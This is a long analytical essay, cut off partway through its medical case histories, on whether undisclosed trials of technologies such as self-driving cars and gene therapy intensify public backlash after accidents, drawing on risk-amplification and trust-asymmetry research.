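# How Not Knowing That a Technology Is on Trial Affects Public Acceptance After Accidents

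## What the public may not know about a trial

Fortune (2019), drawing on the investigators' files, reported that one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The car was on the second loop of a set test route, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was a bystander, meaning a person exposed to a trial without agreeing to take part.

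Many technologies go through a trial phase, a period in which their makers use them to learn whether and how they work, before treating them as finished. Laboratories and closed tracks answer some questions about a new machine, but its makers then have to try it among people. Sometimes this leads to an incident, which is an accident, a harm or an act that nobody authorised. An incident can set off a backlash, a measurable adverse response such as lower acceptance, protest, a suspension or new restrictions. It would be useful to know whether the backlash is worse when people had not known of the trial, because a company's belief about this gives it a reason either to announce its tests or to keep quiet about them.

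### Four kinds of ignorance

"Not knowing" covers several different situations.

People may not know that a trial is taking place. For example, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView for months without telling its users or the platform, according to *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025).

People may know that trials happen without knowing that they are exposed to one. When Facebook altered the News Feed for an experiment, the affected users could not tell, and *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* describes the later dispute over whether accepting the terms of service amounted to consent.

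The public may not know what harms have already been found. In 1957 the German firm Boehringer warned other herbicide makers about dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product. According to Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, Dow filed the letter and forgot it, and by 1962 customers were reporting skin disease.

Finally, the public may not know that an incident has happened. A headline in Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019), published about twenty months after Herzberg's death, gave Uber's record as 37 crashes in 18 months.

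The public may have some of this information and lack the rest. A city's residents may know all about a car company's test programme but nothing about its crashes. Tempe is hard to classify. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, a Delft dissertation on testing technology in public, writes that neither Uber nor the state of Arizona had made the public aware of the experiment. That concerns official notice, but people also spot test cars in their neighbourhoods or watch them on YouTube, as Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mutual Benefit*. An undisclosed trial is therefore best understood as one that the people exposed to it, or the wider public, were not effectively told about. A press release does little to disclose a trial if nobody near the test route reads it.

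The public also finds out about trials in different ways. Krohn and Weyer, two sociologists at Bielefeld, sorted their own cases by how this happened. Some experiments on society are public from the start, others come to light only after an accident, and a few come out only through an investigation. When an accident reveals the trial, people learn of it and of its failure on the same day, and it becomes difficult to tell which of the two they are angry about.

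### What a medical trial tells people

Medicine has the most developed rules for informing and protecting people in trials. Before a trial starts, the researchers submit their plan to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, which checks that they have kept the risks low and that the expected benefits justify them. Each volunteer is then told the purpose, procedure and known risks, and can refuse or leave later. While the trial runs, the researchers watch the data for signs of harm and must be willing to stop. The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traced these duties through the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people in the United States. The Helsinki Declaration also requires researchers to register a study in a public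 database and to compensate people for harm. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration, both before and after approval, and the agency publishes the reports.

In theory, this deals with every kind of ignorance listed above. Volunteers learn from the consent form that there is a trial, that they are in it, and what harms researchers already know about. The published reports cover the incidents.

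Bystanders to self-driving tests get almost none of the information that the Common Rule requires researchers to give participants. One reason is that the rule applies to federally funded research, and companies pay for most of these tests themselves. Goedicke and colleagues argue that the tests still fit the rule's definition of research, since the tests are systematic investigations meant to produce general knowledge. But Goedicke and colleagues use the rule only as a source of ethical norms and do not claim that it legally applies.

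Money is not the whole explanation, because medicine does not protect bystanders either. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, discusses studies that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease that could spread to people outside the study. US regulation sets no specific limit on the risks to those people and does not require anyone to ask them. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* also notes that federal rules require researchers to minimise risks to research subjects but do not mention third parties. Protection therefore depends more on whether someone is a participant or a bystander than on whether the trial is of a medicine or a technology. Medicine looks better mainly because most of the people at risk in a drug trial are participants.

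Even careful researchers leave passers-by uninformed. A team working under a Cornell University review board put robotic trash barrels into a public space, with hidden people steering them. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) reports that the board waived elements of informed consent because the risk was minimal. The team did not seek consent from people who were only incidentally involved, though it conceded that the hidden operators could be called a deception. A waiver that is reasonable for a trash barrel is harder to defend for a two-tonne car, and no review board oversaw the car.

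There are substitutes for individual consent. Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient whether to try a new device, so US rules for emergency research let a board approve the study if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) similarly suggests group agreement, public notices, or a waiver after independent review for online studies, where many subjects never learn that they took part. None of these gives a community a veto. Steel notes that the Food and Drug Administration requires emergency researchers to consider the community's views but not to follow them.

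### Technology as a social experiment

Some scholars argue that the problem is larger than this, because introducing a technology is itself an experiment on society. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the idea in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* and concluded that engineers need informed consent from the public, as doctors need it from patients.

Krohn and Weyer make a related argument from the history of science. They argue that society allows scientists to be wrong on the understanding that their errors stay inside the laboratory. This no longer holds once a reactor or a herbicide goes into general use, because its makers are still learning and other people suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Safety research is their most uncomfortable example, because researchers can confirm a theory of how accidents happen only by observing the kind of accidents it is meant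 to prevent.

Van de Poel uses a simpler test, calling a technology experimental if there is too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, met this test, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. After more than fifty years of operation, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but its waste must be stored for up to 10,000 years, and that storage is still experimental.

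The idea of a trial can be stretched too far. Krohn and Weyer count the flying of Boeing 737-400s as an implicit experiment, because the engine type had a record of trouble before one of the aircraft crashed in Britain in 1989. The manufacturer had built 2,800 of those engines by then. By that standard, much of ordinary life is a trial, and no notice could cover it all. For studying public reactions, it is more useful to say a technology is on trial only while its makers regard it as unfinished. Herzberg's case clearly fits this definition, since the NTSB described Uber's driving system as "developmental".

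Testers cannot ask everyone for consent because they cannot identify everyone who will be exposed, which Mollen calls the identification problem. Uber, for example, could not have listed the people its cars would pass. A tester who does not know who was exposed also cannot debrief them, compensate them or let them withdraw. The EU's AI Act requires informed consent from the subjects of some real-world tests of high-risk AI, but someone still has to work out who the subjects are.

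Van de Poel adds that it might be wrong to ask everyone for consent even if it were possible, because each person could then veto a project that could benefit all the others. Patients mostly decide about risks to themselves, but the neighbours of a chemical plant share one risk and cannot each choose a different amount of it. Martin and Schinzinger had anticipated this problem and proposed spreading the information that a rational person would need and letting a group that represents the people affected consent for them. Van de Poel doubts that this works. If the group must be unanimous, any member can veto the project, and if a majority is enough, this is no longer informed consent in the usual sense. With a new technology, the necessary information may also not exist yet.

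Steel rejects the demand for individual consent because people routinely impose small risks on one another without asking. A driver slightly endangers every pedestrian on the route, but no pedestrian has a right to forbid the trip. The community does have the right to set the rules for driving, which in a democracy it exercises through law. On this view, researchers who obey the law of a legitimate state already have the community's permission. The argument is persuasive for ordinary driving, where legislatures have spent a century on the rules, but weaker where the rules barely exist. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving self-driving tests when Herzberg died, so the state's permission did not reflect much judgement about the risk. Goedicke and colleagues argue that approval by public authorities can stand in for consent only if the testers tell those authorities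 what is happening.

The dispute is about permission and largely leaves aside whether people are told about the trial. Van de Poel's own list of sixteen conditions for responsible experiments includes approval by democratically legitimised bodies and, as a separate condition, informing the people involved. A tester who cannot ask every pedestrian for permission can still put up signs, mark the cars and report crashes publicly. Most of the ignorance described above could be avoided in these ways.

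Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, raises another difficulty in comparing the two fields. Nearly everyone shares the goals of medicine, so patients ask whether a treatment is worth the risk and seldom whether it should exist, but people do ask whether a technology should exist. Opponents of new phone masts in the Netherlands, for example, said they saw no need for the service at all. Commercial motives lower trust further. People may therefore react differently to a death in a hospital trial and a death on a test route, even when the victims knew equally little.

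### What a reaction consists of

Reports of a backlash tend to combine several attitudes. Acceptance is willingness to use a technology or to have it nearby. Competence trust is the belief that an operator's technology works as it should. Honesty trust is the belief that the operator tells the truth, including about failures. Support for regulation is the wish for rules, inspections or licences.

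A single accident can push trust in a technology's competence and trust in its developer's honesty in opposite directions. Suppose a test car injures a cyclist and the company announces it the same afternoon, with the video. Trust in the car's competence should fall, but trust in the company's honesty may hold or even rise because it disclosed the crash. If the company had hidden the crash and a newspaper had found it, trust in its honesty would probably collapse, though the car would be no worse. Support for regulation could grow in both cases, including among people who would still like to ride in the car.

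In practice, one person can hold different attitudes toward a crash, the company involved, the technology and its regulation. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attached a statement to the Tempe report in which he called the crash predictable and avoidable, credited Uber with prompt repairs, said that automation in vehicles has great potential, and told the federal road safety agency to start regulating. Counting his statement only as opposition to self-driving cars would misrepresent most of it.

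Surveys show something similar among the public. Devin Gladden's *When Will We Trust Self-Driving Cars?* (Belfer Center, 2021) reports a poll of US drivers by AAA, the American motoring association. In it, 47% said they would feel less safe sharing major freeways with self-driving cars, and 34% favoured testing them on public roads. Since 53% did not say they would feel less safe, at least 19% did not expect to feel less safe on the freeway but still did not favour the tests. For those drivers, at least, feeling safe near a car is separate from agreeing to be part of its trial.

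### Two rival answers

One view is that people react worse to an accident if they did not know the technology was on trial. Those who learn of the trial through the accident have two complaints, that the technology failed and that nobody told them. Better engineering can address the failure but not the lack of disclosure, which damages trust in the operator's honesty. That distrust may spread to other operators who had been open about their trials.

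The opposing view is that public ignorance protects the technology, because few people notice. Between 1963 and 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission funded experiments in Idaho in which people took in radioactive iodine by breathing on a contaminated pasture or drinking milk from cows that had grazed there. Krohn and Weyer found the details in a 1986 congressional report. For about twenty years, hardly anyone outside the programme knew enough to object.

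Cases like that one also distort the evidence, because researchers can study only the hidden trials that eventually came out. A history made up of scandals will therefore make secrecy look riskier than it was for the people who practised it. The two answers can also both be true, since secrecy may reduce the number of people who ever react to an incident while making those who do find out much angrier.

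## What theories of risk and trust predict

Research on risk and trust gives some support both to the view that public ignorance of a trial worsens the backlash after an accident and to the view that it prevents one. Most of this research concerns nuclear power, food and medicines, which people already knew about, so applying it to undisclosed trials takes some inference. It helps explain why a small accident can cause an uproar and how people revise their trust in the managers afterwards.

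### Accidents as signals

Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, a train wreck with many deaths is much worse than a minor accident at a nuclear reactor, yet the reactor accident often causes more alarm. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Perception of risk* (1987), traced part of the difference to signal value, meaning how much an accident seems to reveal about future dangers. People understand trains, so another wreck does little to change how dangerous they think trains are. A small accident in a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory may suggest that nobody understands or controls the system and that worse will follow.

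If a company running a trial warns people that the system may fail, the first failure surprises them less and so has less signal value. But people also learn from the warning that the system is new and that its makers do not fully understand it, and a small accident causes the most alarm under those conditions. The company therefore cannot decide whether to warn people based on signal value alone.

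An accident or scandal can also reveal something about the people in charge. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, listed events that might have high signal value and the message the public might take from each. News that waste has spread beyond a hazardous site suggests that the managers have lost control, which would lower competence trust. When a regulator or company official resigns "in conscience", people may conclude that the managers are concealing risks, which would lower honesty trust. The discovery of an undisclosed trial is closer to the resignation, because it reveals something the managers did not tell the public. These are hypotheses, however, and Kasperson and colleagues did not measure anyone's reaction to the events.

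### How a small event grows

Signal value is part of Kasperson and colleagues' theory of the social amplification of risk. They took the idea from communications theory, in which every relay between a source and a receiver strengthens some parts of a message, weakens others and adds some of its own. They call the weakening attenuation.

Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Most people learned of it secondhand, through what they call amplification stations. These include the scientists who assess a risk, the company, public agencies, journalists, activists, and friends and neighbours. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it, checks the interpretation with others and decides whether to tolerate the risk or act against it. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when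 experts dispute the facts, when reports are dramatic or when the words call up frightening images. At Three Mile Island, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.

People then judge the event by mental shortcuts and their own values, political groups take it up, and its signal value affects what people expect to happen next. A place or an industry may acquire a stigma, a bad name that makes people avoid it. These responses lead to secondary impacts such as lost sales, protests, higher insurance costs and new regulation, sometimes including rules that had little chance before the accident. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radiation released at Three Mile Island was unlikely to kill anyone, yet after the accident the plant's owner suffered enormous losses, reactors worldwide ran less, regulation tightened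 and opposition to nuclear power grew.

People also react to the secondary impacts, which spreads the effects further. These effects sometimes change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

Companies uninvolved in an incident can also be harmed by it. Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. Distrust of one secretive operator could spread to open ones in the same way.

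Attenuation can begin with the first people to handle the information. In 1984, amid public worry about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide. Although the agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source, the public heard about tainted food and water but not about exposure through the air.

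An undisclosed trial is an extreme case of this. If the operator tells nobody, journalists and activists have nothing to amplify, which fits the twenty quiet years after the radioactive iodine experiments in Idaho. Once the trial becomes public, however, the earlier silence gives journalists a dramatic story of exposure and puts the operator's past statements in dispute, both of which increase amplification.

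Some evidence supports the theory. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which the risk described in a message about a controversial topic grew as the message passed along a chain of people. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* reports an analysis of 128 hazard events, in which social processes substantially shaped the economic and social impacts, and the amount of amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk. But such a database, like a history of scandals, leaves out events that stayed hidden. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict a controversy. The framework is better suited to tracing how a backlash grew than to forecasting its size.

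Another theory, which Sandman and colleagues (1993) attribute to Mazur, is that people worry more about a disputed risk when the media provide more technical information about it, even if experts find the information reassuring. Mentioning a possible problem may make it seem more likely. If Mazur is right, a company that reports every minor fault in a trial will raise concern with each report, even if it also gains trust in its honesty. The evidence is unsettled, since studies have had mixed results on whether technical knowledge increases support for controversial technologies.

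### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that many conflicts over risk come from distrust more than from public ignorance. He also called trust fragile because people build it slowly and can lose it after a single mishap, an idea that became known as the asymmetry principle.

Slovic and colleagues asked participants how much each of 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant would change their trust. Some statements were good news (the plant keeps good records) and some were bad (its record-keeping is poor). *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic explained the difference partly by arguing that bad news usually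 comes as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas a day of safe operation gives people nothing to notice.

The ranking of the statements is more relevant to undisclosed trials than the averages are. Of the 19 pieces of bad news, falsified records did the most damage, and a covered-up problem and an official's lie to the government were among the worst five. A serious accident that the plant brought under control was one of the least damaging, and little communication with the community was also among the less damaging. The harm from not disclosing a trial may therefore depend on whether people see the silence as poor communication or as a cover-up.

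Participants gave the plant credit for openness mainly when it took concrete steps, such as notifying neighbours of problems and letting the community see its records. They gave it little credit for the absence of evidence that it withheld information.

Later researchers found that the asymmetry depends partly on what people already believed. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the greater effect overall, but respondents with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit those views. Similarly, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news.

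Even a disaster may not change people's attitudes much. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, including to an existing plant about 16 km away, but only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

Many people will not yet have a settled view of a technology on trial. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey, bad news had more influence than good news on people with intermediate attitudes. If the same holds for other technologies, an incident can do the most harm to public acceptance during the trial phase.

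The asymmetry also varies with the industry and the kind of news. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, compared single events with general policies. On a scale from −3 to +3, one good event at a nuclear plant raised trust by 0.83, while one bad event lowered it by 1.55. Good policies raised trust by 1.69 and bad ones lowered it by 1.68. In the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably, good policies had a larger effect than bad ones. An operator might therefore gain more trust from a policy of publicly reporting every crash than from publicity about one crash it handled well.

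In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, the same two psychologists, White and Eiser (2006), examined which mistakes damage trust. Participants read about managers who detected a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that there was no danger. In each case the managers were either open about what had happened or kept it quiet. Eiser and White report that in a version set in a nuclear plant, trust rose by 0.22 on average when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. Even managers who had raised a false alarm gained trust if they were open about it.

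Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted in a press statement that they had wrongly ignored signs of corrosion before a toxic release.

These results suggest that people forgive even serious errors more readily than concealment, but participants judged short descriptions of single events. Eiser and White note that people would probably not tolerate a long run of false alarms. The experiments also tested openness about a particular event, whereas an operator that announces a trial does so before anything has happened. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) describes a survey experiment on 393 student nurses that is slightly closer to this case. It showed that open communication about risks at work was important for building trust in the people who manage them. Experiments that forewarn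 only some participants are a more direct test.

### Harm from a protector

Koehler and Gershoff's *Safety First?* describes a general tendency among consumers to accept less overall protection in order to eliminate a very small chance of betrayal, meaning harm caused by the safety product itself. For example, some people will choose a vaccine that leaves them with a 2% chance of catching a disease over one that leaves a 1% chance but adds a 0.01% chance of catching the disease from the vaccine, even though the second vaccine's total risk is only 1.01%. In the paper's five studies, the tendency weakened when something dampened the emotional response, for example when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action or when people were choosing for somebody else.

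This reaction is not obviously a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had discussed such reactions as moral heuristics, or rules of thumb for moral judgement, and Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defended them in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. One argument in their favour is that a betrayal gives people information. Someone whose vaccine caused the disease, for example, can use that information when deciding whether to trust its makers again.

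Economists have found a related effect in games played for money. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) compared two risks with the same payoffs and probabilities in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. One depended on a chance device and the other on whether another player proved trustworthy. Participants stated how likely the good outcome would have to be before they would take each risk, and they were less willing to take the one that depended on another person. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a later laboratory study, raises the objection that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, could account for some of the difference in earlier experiments.

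Betrayal requires some earlier reliance, which limits how far this research applies to bystanders. A pedestrian who has never heard of a test car has not relied on it for protection. But patients rely on their doctors, and residents rely on the state to keep dangerous machines off the road. Betrayal research therefore predicts harsher judgements of hospitals and regulators than of a car company the victim had never dealt with. Failing to tell people about a trial is also an omission, which might soften their reaction. That is a guess, because Koehler and Gershoff studied harm from safety products, not what the makers disclosed.

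People may also prefer not to find out about a betrayal. *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion* describes an experiment on the option to avoid painful knowledge, which it says many successful institutions offer. Bystanders to an undisclosed trial differ from people who take that option because they never chose not to know.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers helps to separate competence trust from honesty trust. It is only an illustration.

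Anna and Ben use the same new device. Anna thinks it is a finished product and expects it to fail once in 1,000 uses. The maker has told Ben that it is on trial, and he expects one failure in 100. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, can represent each belief as an imaginary record of past use. Anna's is Beta(1, 999), or 1 failure and 999 successes, and Ben's is Beta(1, 99), or 1 failure and 99 successes. Anna and Ben each update their beliefs by adding new failures and successes to their records.

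The device then fails once in 100 uses. Anna's record becomes 2 failures in 1,100 uses, and Ben's becomes 2 in 200.

| | Anna (believes it is finished) | Ben (knows it is on trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate beforehand | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 uses, as judged beforehand | 9% | 50% |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 0.18% | 1.00% |

Because Ben was warned, the failure does not shock him. He thought a failure as likely as not, and his estimate of the failure rate stays the same after one happens, while Anna's nearly doubles. But Ben still expects more than five times as many failures as Anna does, so the warning has reduced his trust in the maker's competence.

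The gap between Ben's and Anna's estimates shrinks with use. Anna's record always contains 900 more imaginary successes than Ben's, but they matter less as real experience accumulates. After 9,000 uses with the same results, Ben's estimate would be only about 10% higher than hers.

The size of Anna's shock also depends on how firmly she held her belief. If she had expected the same one failure in 1,000 on thinner evidence, with a belief of Beta(0.1, 99.9), the single failure would have raised her estimate to 0.55%.

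Now suppose Anna finds out that the device had been on trial. She had previously put the probability that the maker was candid at 0.7. She thinks a candid maker would not tell users with probability 0.2, perhaps through an oversight, and an uncandid one with probability 0.8. The probability that the maker is candid and stayed silent is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that it is uncandid and stayed silent is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Her belief that the maker is candid therefore falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. If Ben started from the same assumptions, the maker's announcement raised his belief to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90.

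In this example silence lowers Anna's trust more than openness raises it, but only because she began by trusting the maker. If her starting belief were 0.3, openness would raise it by 0.33 and silence would lower it by 0.20. Real people seem to be less mechanical. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents, for example, interpreted events to fit their existing views. If Anna likes the maker, she might decide that a candid company would stay silent half the time, and her belief would then fall only to 0.59.

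### The prediction and what would contradict it

Once Anna knows about the trial, she has little reason to keep her estimate of 0.18%, because the maker itself considered the device unfinished. If she adopts Ben's estimate, they agree about the device but still disagree about the maker. Ben puts the probability that the maker is candid at 0.90, while Anna puts it at 0.37.

Theories of risk and trust predict that an operator's silence about a trial does harm mainly by reducing trust in the operator's honesty, and only if people discover the silence. Until then, silence should protect the operator's reputation, because people who don't know about the trial think better of the device than people who do, even after it has failed. A serious accident makes discovery much more likely, because investigators and journalists start asking questions.

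Competence trust and honesty trust may be less separate than they are in the example. If Anna doubts the maker's word, she may also doubt its safety figures and expect more than one failure in 100. The silence would still be the cause, but the effect would show up in her opinion of the device.

A good test would describe the same accident to three groups of people, one told of the trial beforehand, one told afterwards and one never told. The prediction would be wrong if learning that the trial had been kept quiet left ratings of the operator's honesty unchanged, or lowered them far less than ratings of the technology. It would also be wrong if people who were never told reacted more harshly than those told beforehand, because surprise alone would then explain the difference. If people took a forewarning as an excuse prepared in advance, openness would itself reduce trust in the operator's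 honesty, an effect the example leaves out. Real accidents give a weaker test, because disclosed and undisclosed trials usually differ in much more than disclosure.

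## Case histories from medicine

Volunteers in a medical trial normally know that they are in one. Medical scandals therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an operator hides a whole trial, but much about what happens when researchers hide known harms. Thalidomide and the Tuskegee syphilis study are exceptions, because many of the American patients did not know they were in an experiment.

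### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled it. In 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial that used a disabled cold virus to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into the liver. James Wilson, director of the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, sponsored the trial.

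Steinbrook writes in *The Gelsinger Case* that the researchers gave six groups of volunteers progressively larger doses to find a safe one, and did not expect anyone to benefit directly. Gelsinger knew this, and his father, Paul, recalled in the Science History Institute podcast *Gene Therapy's Dark Ages* (2025) that his son wanted to save babies born with the severe form of the disease.

The consent form warned that the virus might inflame the liver, which could threaten volunteers' lives and mean they needed a transplant. But the researchers left out two things they had learned. Monkeys had died after high doses of related viruses, and blood tests had shown severe, though not life-threatening, liver reactions in some earlier volunteers. Paul Gelsinger remembered reading about flu-like side effects and concluding that everything was under control.

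The US Food and Drug Administration's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) explains why the agency later moved to bar Wilson from testing experimental drugs. The trial's written plan required the team to stop if even one volunteer had a severe reaction, but the team continued after two had severe liver reactions. In October 1998 researchers gave a monkey the same version of the virus as the volunteers, and within two days it developed a dangerous clotting disorder. Two monkeys that received related versions became so ill that the researchers put them down. Three weeks after the first monkey's infusion, the team treated another volunteer without changing the consent form. In August 1999 Wilson assured the university's review board that there had been no serious adverse effects and that all the participants "have remained well".

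Gelsinger received the highest dose on September 13, 1999. Steinbrook writes that the team should have excluded him because his liver function that day did not meet the trial's entry rules. By the next day he was jaundiced and confused. His organs failed, and he died on September 17, 98 hours after the infusion. The researchers promptly told his family and the authorities about the reaction. A Tucson newspaper reported the death, and the Washington Post brought it to national attention on September 29.

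In January 2000, after several inspections, the FDA closed all the institute's trials on people. The University of Pennsylvania permanently ended the institute's human research that May, and the institute closed in 2002. Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within two months. In 2005 the university and the Children's National Medical Center, where one of the lead researchers worked, each paid a little over $500,000 to settle federal civil charges, without accepting the government's allegations. Wilson agreed to restrictions on his research with people until 2010.

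### What the concealment added

After his son died, Paul Gelsinger defended the researchers for months while newspapers exposed flaws in their work. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Mistakes Were Made (by Geneticist James Wilson)*, he kept supporting them even after learning that monkeys had died, because he was assured that adjustments had followed. He changed his mind in December 1999 at a public meeting of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which reviewed gene therapy trials for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). There he learned that the treatment had never worked in any human subject. Steinbrook quotes him as saying that he had believed otherwise because of conversations with Mark Batshaw, one of the lead researchers.

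The father forgave a death and a known danger, but withdrew his trust when he concluded that the doctors had let him believe something false. This order of events fits the theory that concealment does harm by reducing people's trust in the honesty of those responsible, and only once they discover it. However, one father's experience cannot prove a general rule, and the revelations had been accumulating for weeks.

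Wilson gave his own account in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009). He had agreed to write such an article as part of the settlement, so he had reasons both to apologise and to defend himself. He calls the faults in running the trial "absolutely unacceptable", but he maintains that the immune reaction that killed Gelsinger was not predictable from the data available at the time.

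Wilson also explains why the team withheld the newer monkey results. It had already reported the deaths caused by the earliest version of the virus. It ran the later experiments for a separate trial on liver cancer, discussed them at a meeting, decided that they added nothing new and planned to include them in its next annual report to the FDA. The monkeys that received the version used in Gelsinger's trial survived, although their dose was many times larger than his. By Wilson's account, nobody plotted to deceive the volunteers or meant to withhold information. The FDA still judged the decision wrong. Wilson later advised researchers to report anything they find themselves thinking about reporting.

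Even if Wilson is right about the biology, the concealment may have contributed to the death. If the team had followed its own stopping rule, the trial might have been on hold when Gelsinger arrived. If he had known about the monkeys and the earlier liver reactions, he might have stayed at home, even if that information could not have predicted the fatal reaction.

The official consequences of the death are easier to separate from those of the violations. The death alone stopped one trial immediately. The FDA closed the institute's other trials only after its inspectors found violations, and Wilson lost his right to lead clinical research for years, more because of the violations than the death. The inspectors probably would not have come without the death, though.

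The researchers had disclosed their financial interests in one sentence on page 11 of the consent form. It stated that the university, Wilson and Genovo, a company in which Wilson held an interest, would gain from a successful outcome. Steinbrook calls such a sentence highly unusual for its time. However, it gave no amounts, and Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of the company. When another firm agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson's share was worth about $13.5 million on paper. The patient's family was still furious to learn of his stake, Zimmer (2013) reported in *Wired*. Wilson concluded that disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough. Disclosure in a consent form does very little to protect an operator's reputation if the reader doesn't take it in.

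### The reports that nobody had seen

After Gelsinger's death, the NIH and the FDA reminded researchers that they had to report serious harms in gene therapy trials. The NIH soon received many overdue reports. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*, summarising the newspaper coverage, gives a total of 691 "serious adverse events", 652 of which researchers had not previously reported to the NIH. The events occurred over about seven years, during which some 4,000 people took part in such trials.

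The total includes people whom gene therapy may not have harmed, because many of the patients were terminally ill and it was often unclear whether the treatment or the disease had caused a death. In one trial that the NIH now learned about, three of the first six participants had died, and all of them had advanced cancer. The researchers had suspended that trial in June 1999, three months before Gelsinger's infusion, but the NIH did not know.

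According to the British charity Progress Educational Trust, researchers had reported most of the events to the FDA, which kept such information confidential, but few to the NIH, which published it. The FDA therefore knew about many harms that were unknown to other scientists, prospective volunteers and the public.

Some researchers excused their failure to tell the NIH by saying they thought the duty had lapsed in 1996, when the agency lost the power to approve or reject trials, although every NIH approval letter had stated the duty plainly. Others admitted that publicity about deaths could shake investors' confidence in a gene therapy company. The problem had been growing before the scandal. In a notice quoted in Relias Media's *NIH*, the agency complained that some investigators and sponsors had begun to label adverse events confidential, which kept the information from the advisory committee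 and out of its public meetings.

Confidentiality protected gene therapy for years, during which hundreds of harms caused no uproar. After a single death, all of them came to light within months, and suspicion of one institute spread to the rest of the field. This wider distrust was partly deserved because many gene therapy researchers, unlike the blameless French cheesemakers, had failed to report harms.

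The government responded with more openness. A working group argued in the NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that only a fair and open system could restore public confidence. It recommended that no volunteer enter a trial until the advisory committee had finished reviewing that trial. In 2004 the NIH and the FDA opened an online public database of gene therapy trials, which researchers could also use to report adverse events.

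### Leukaemia in the French trial

Babies with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), or bubble-boy disease, lack working T cells, which the immune system needs, and die within a year without treatment. A bone marrow transplant from a perfectly matched sibling can cure them, but at most one in five has such a donor, and transplants from partly matched donors kill 20 to 30% of patients. *Severe Combined Immuno-Deficiency* (2002), a statement by the French medicines agency, Afssaps, gives these figures. From March 1999, doctors at the Necker hospital in Paris, led by Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and Alain Fischer, took marrow cells from affected children, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene and returned the cells. The treatment gave eight of the first ten patients a working immune system and a normal life.

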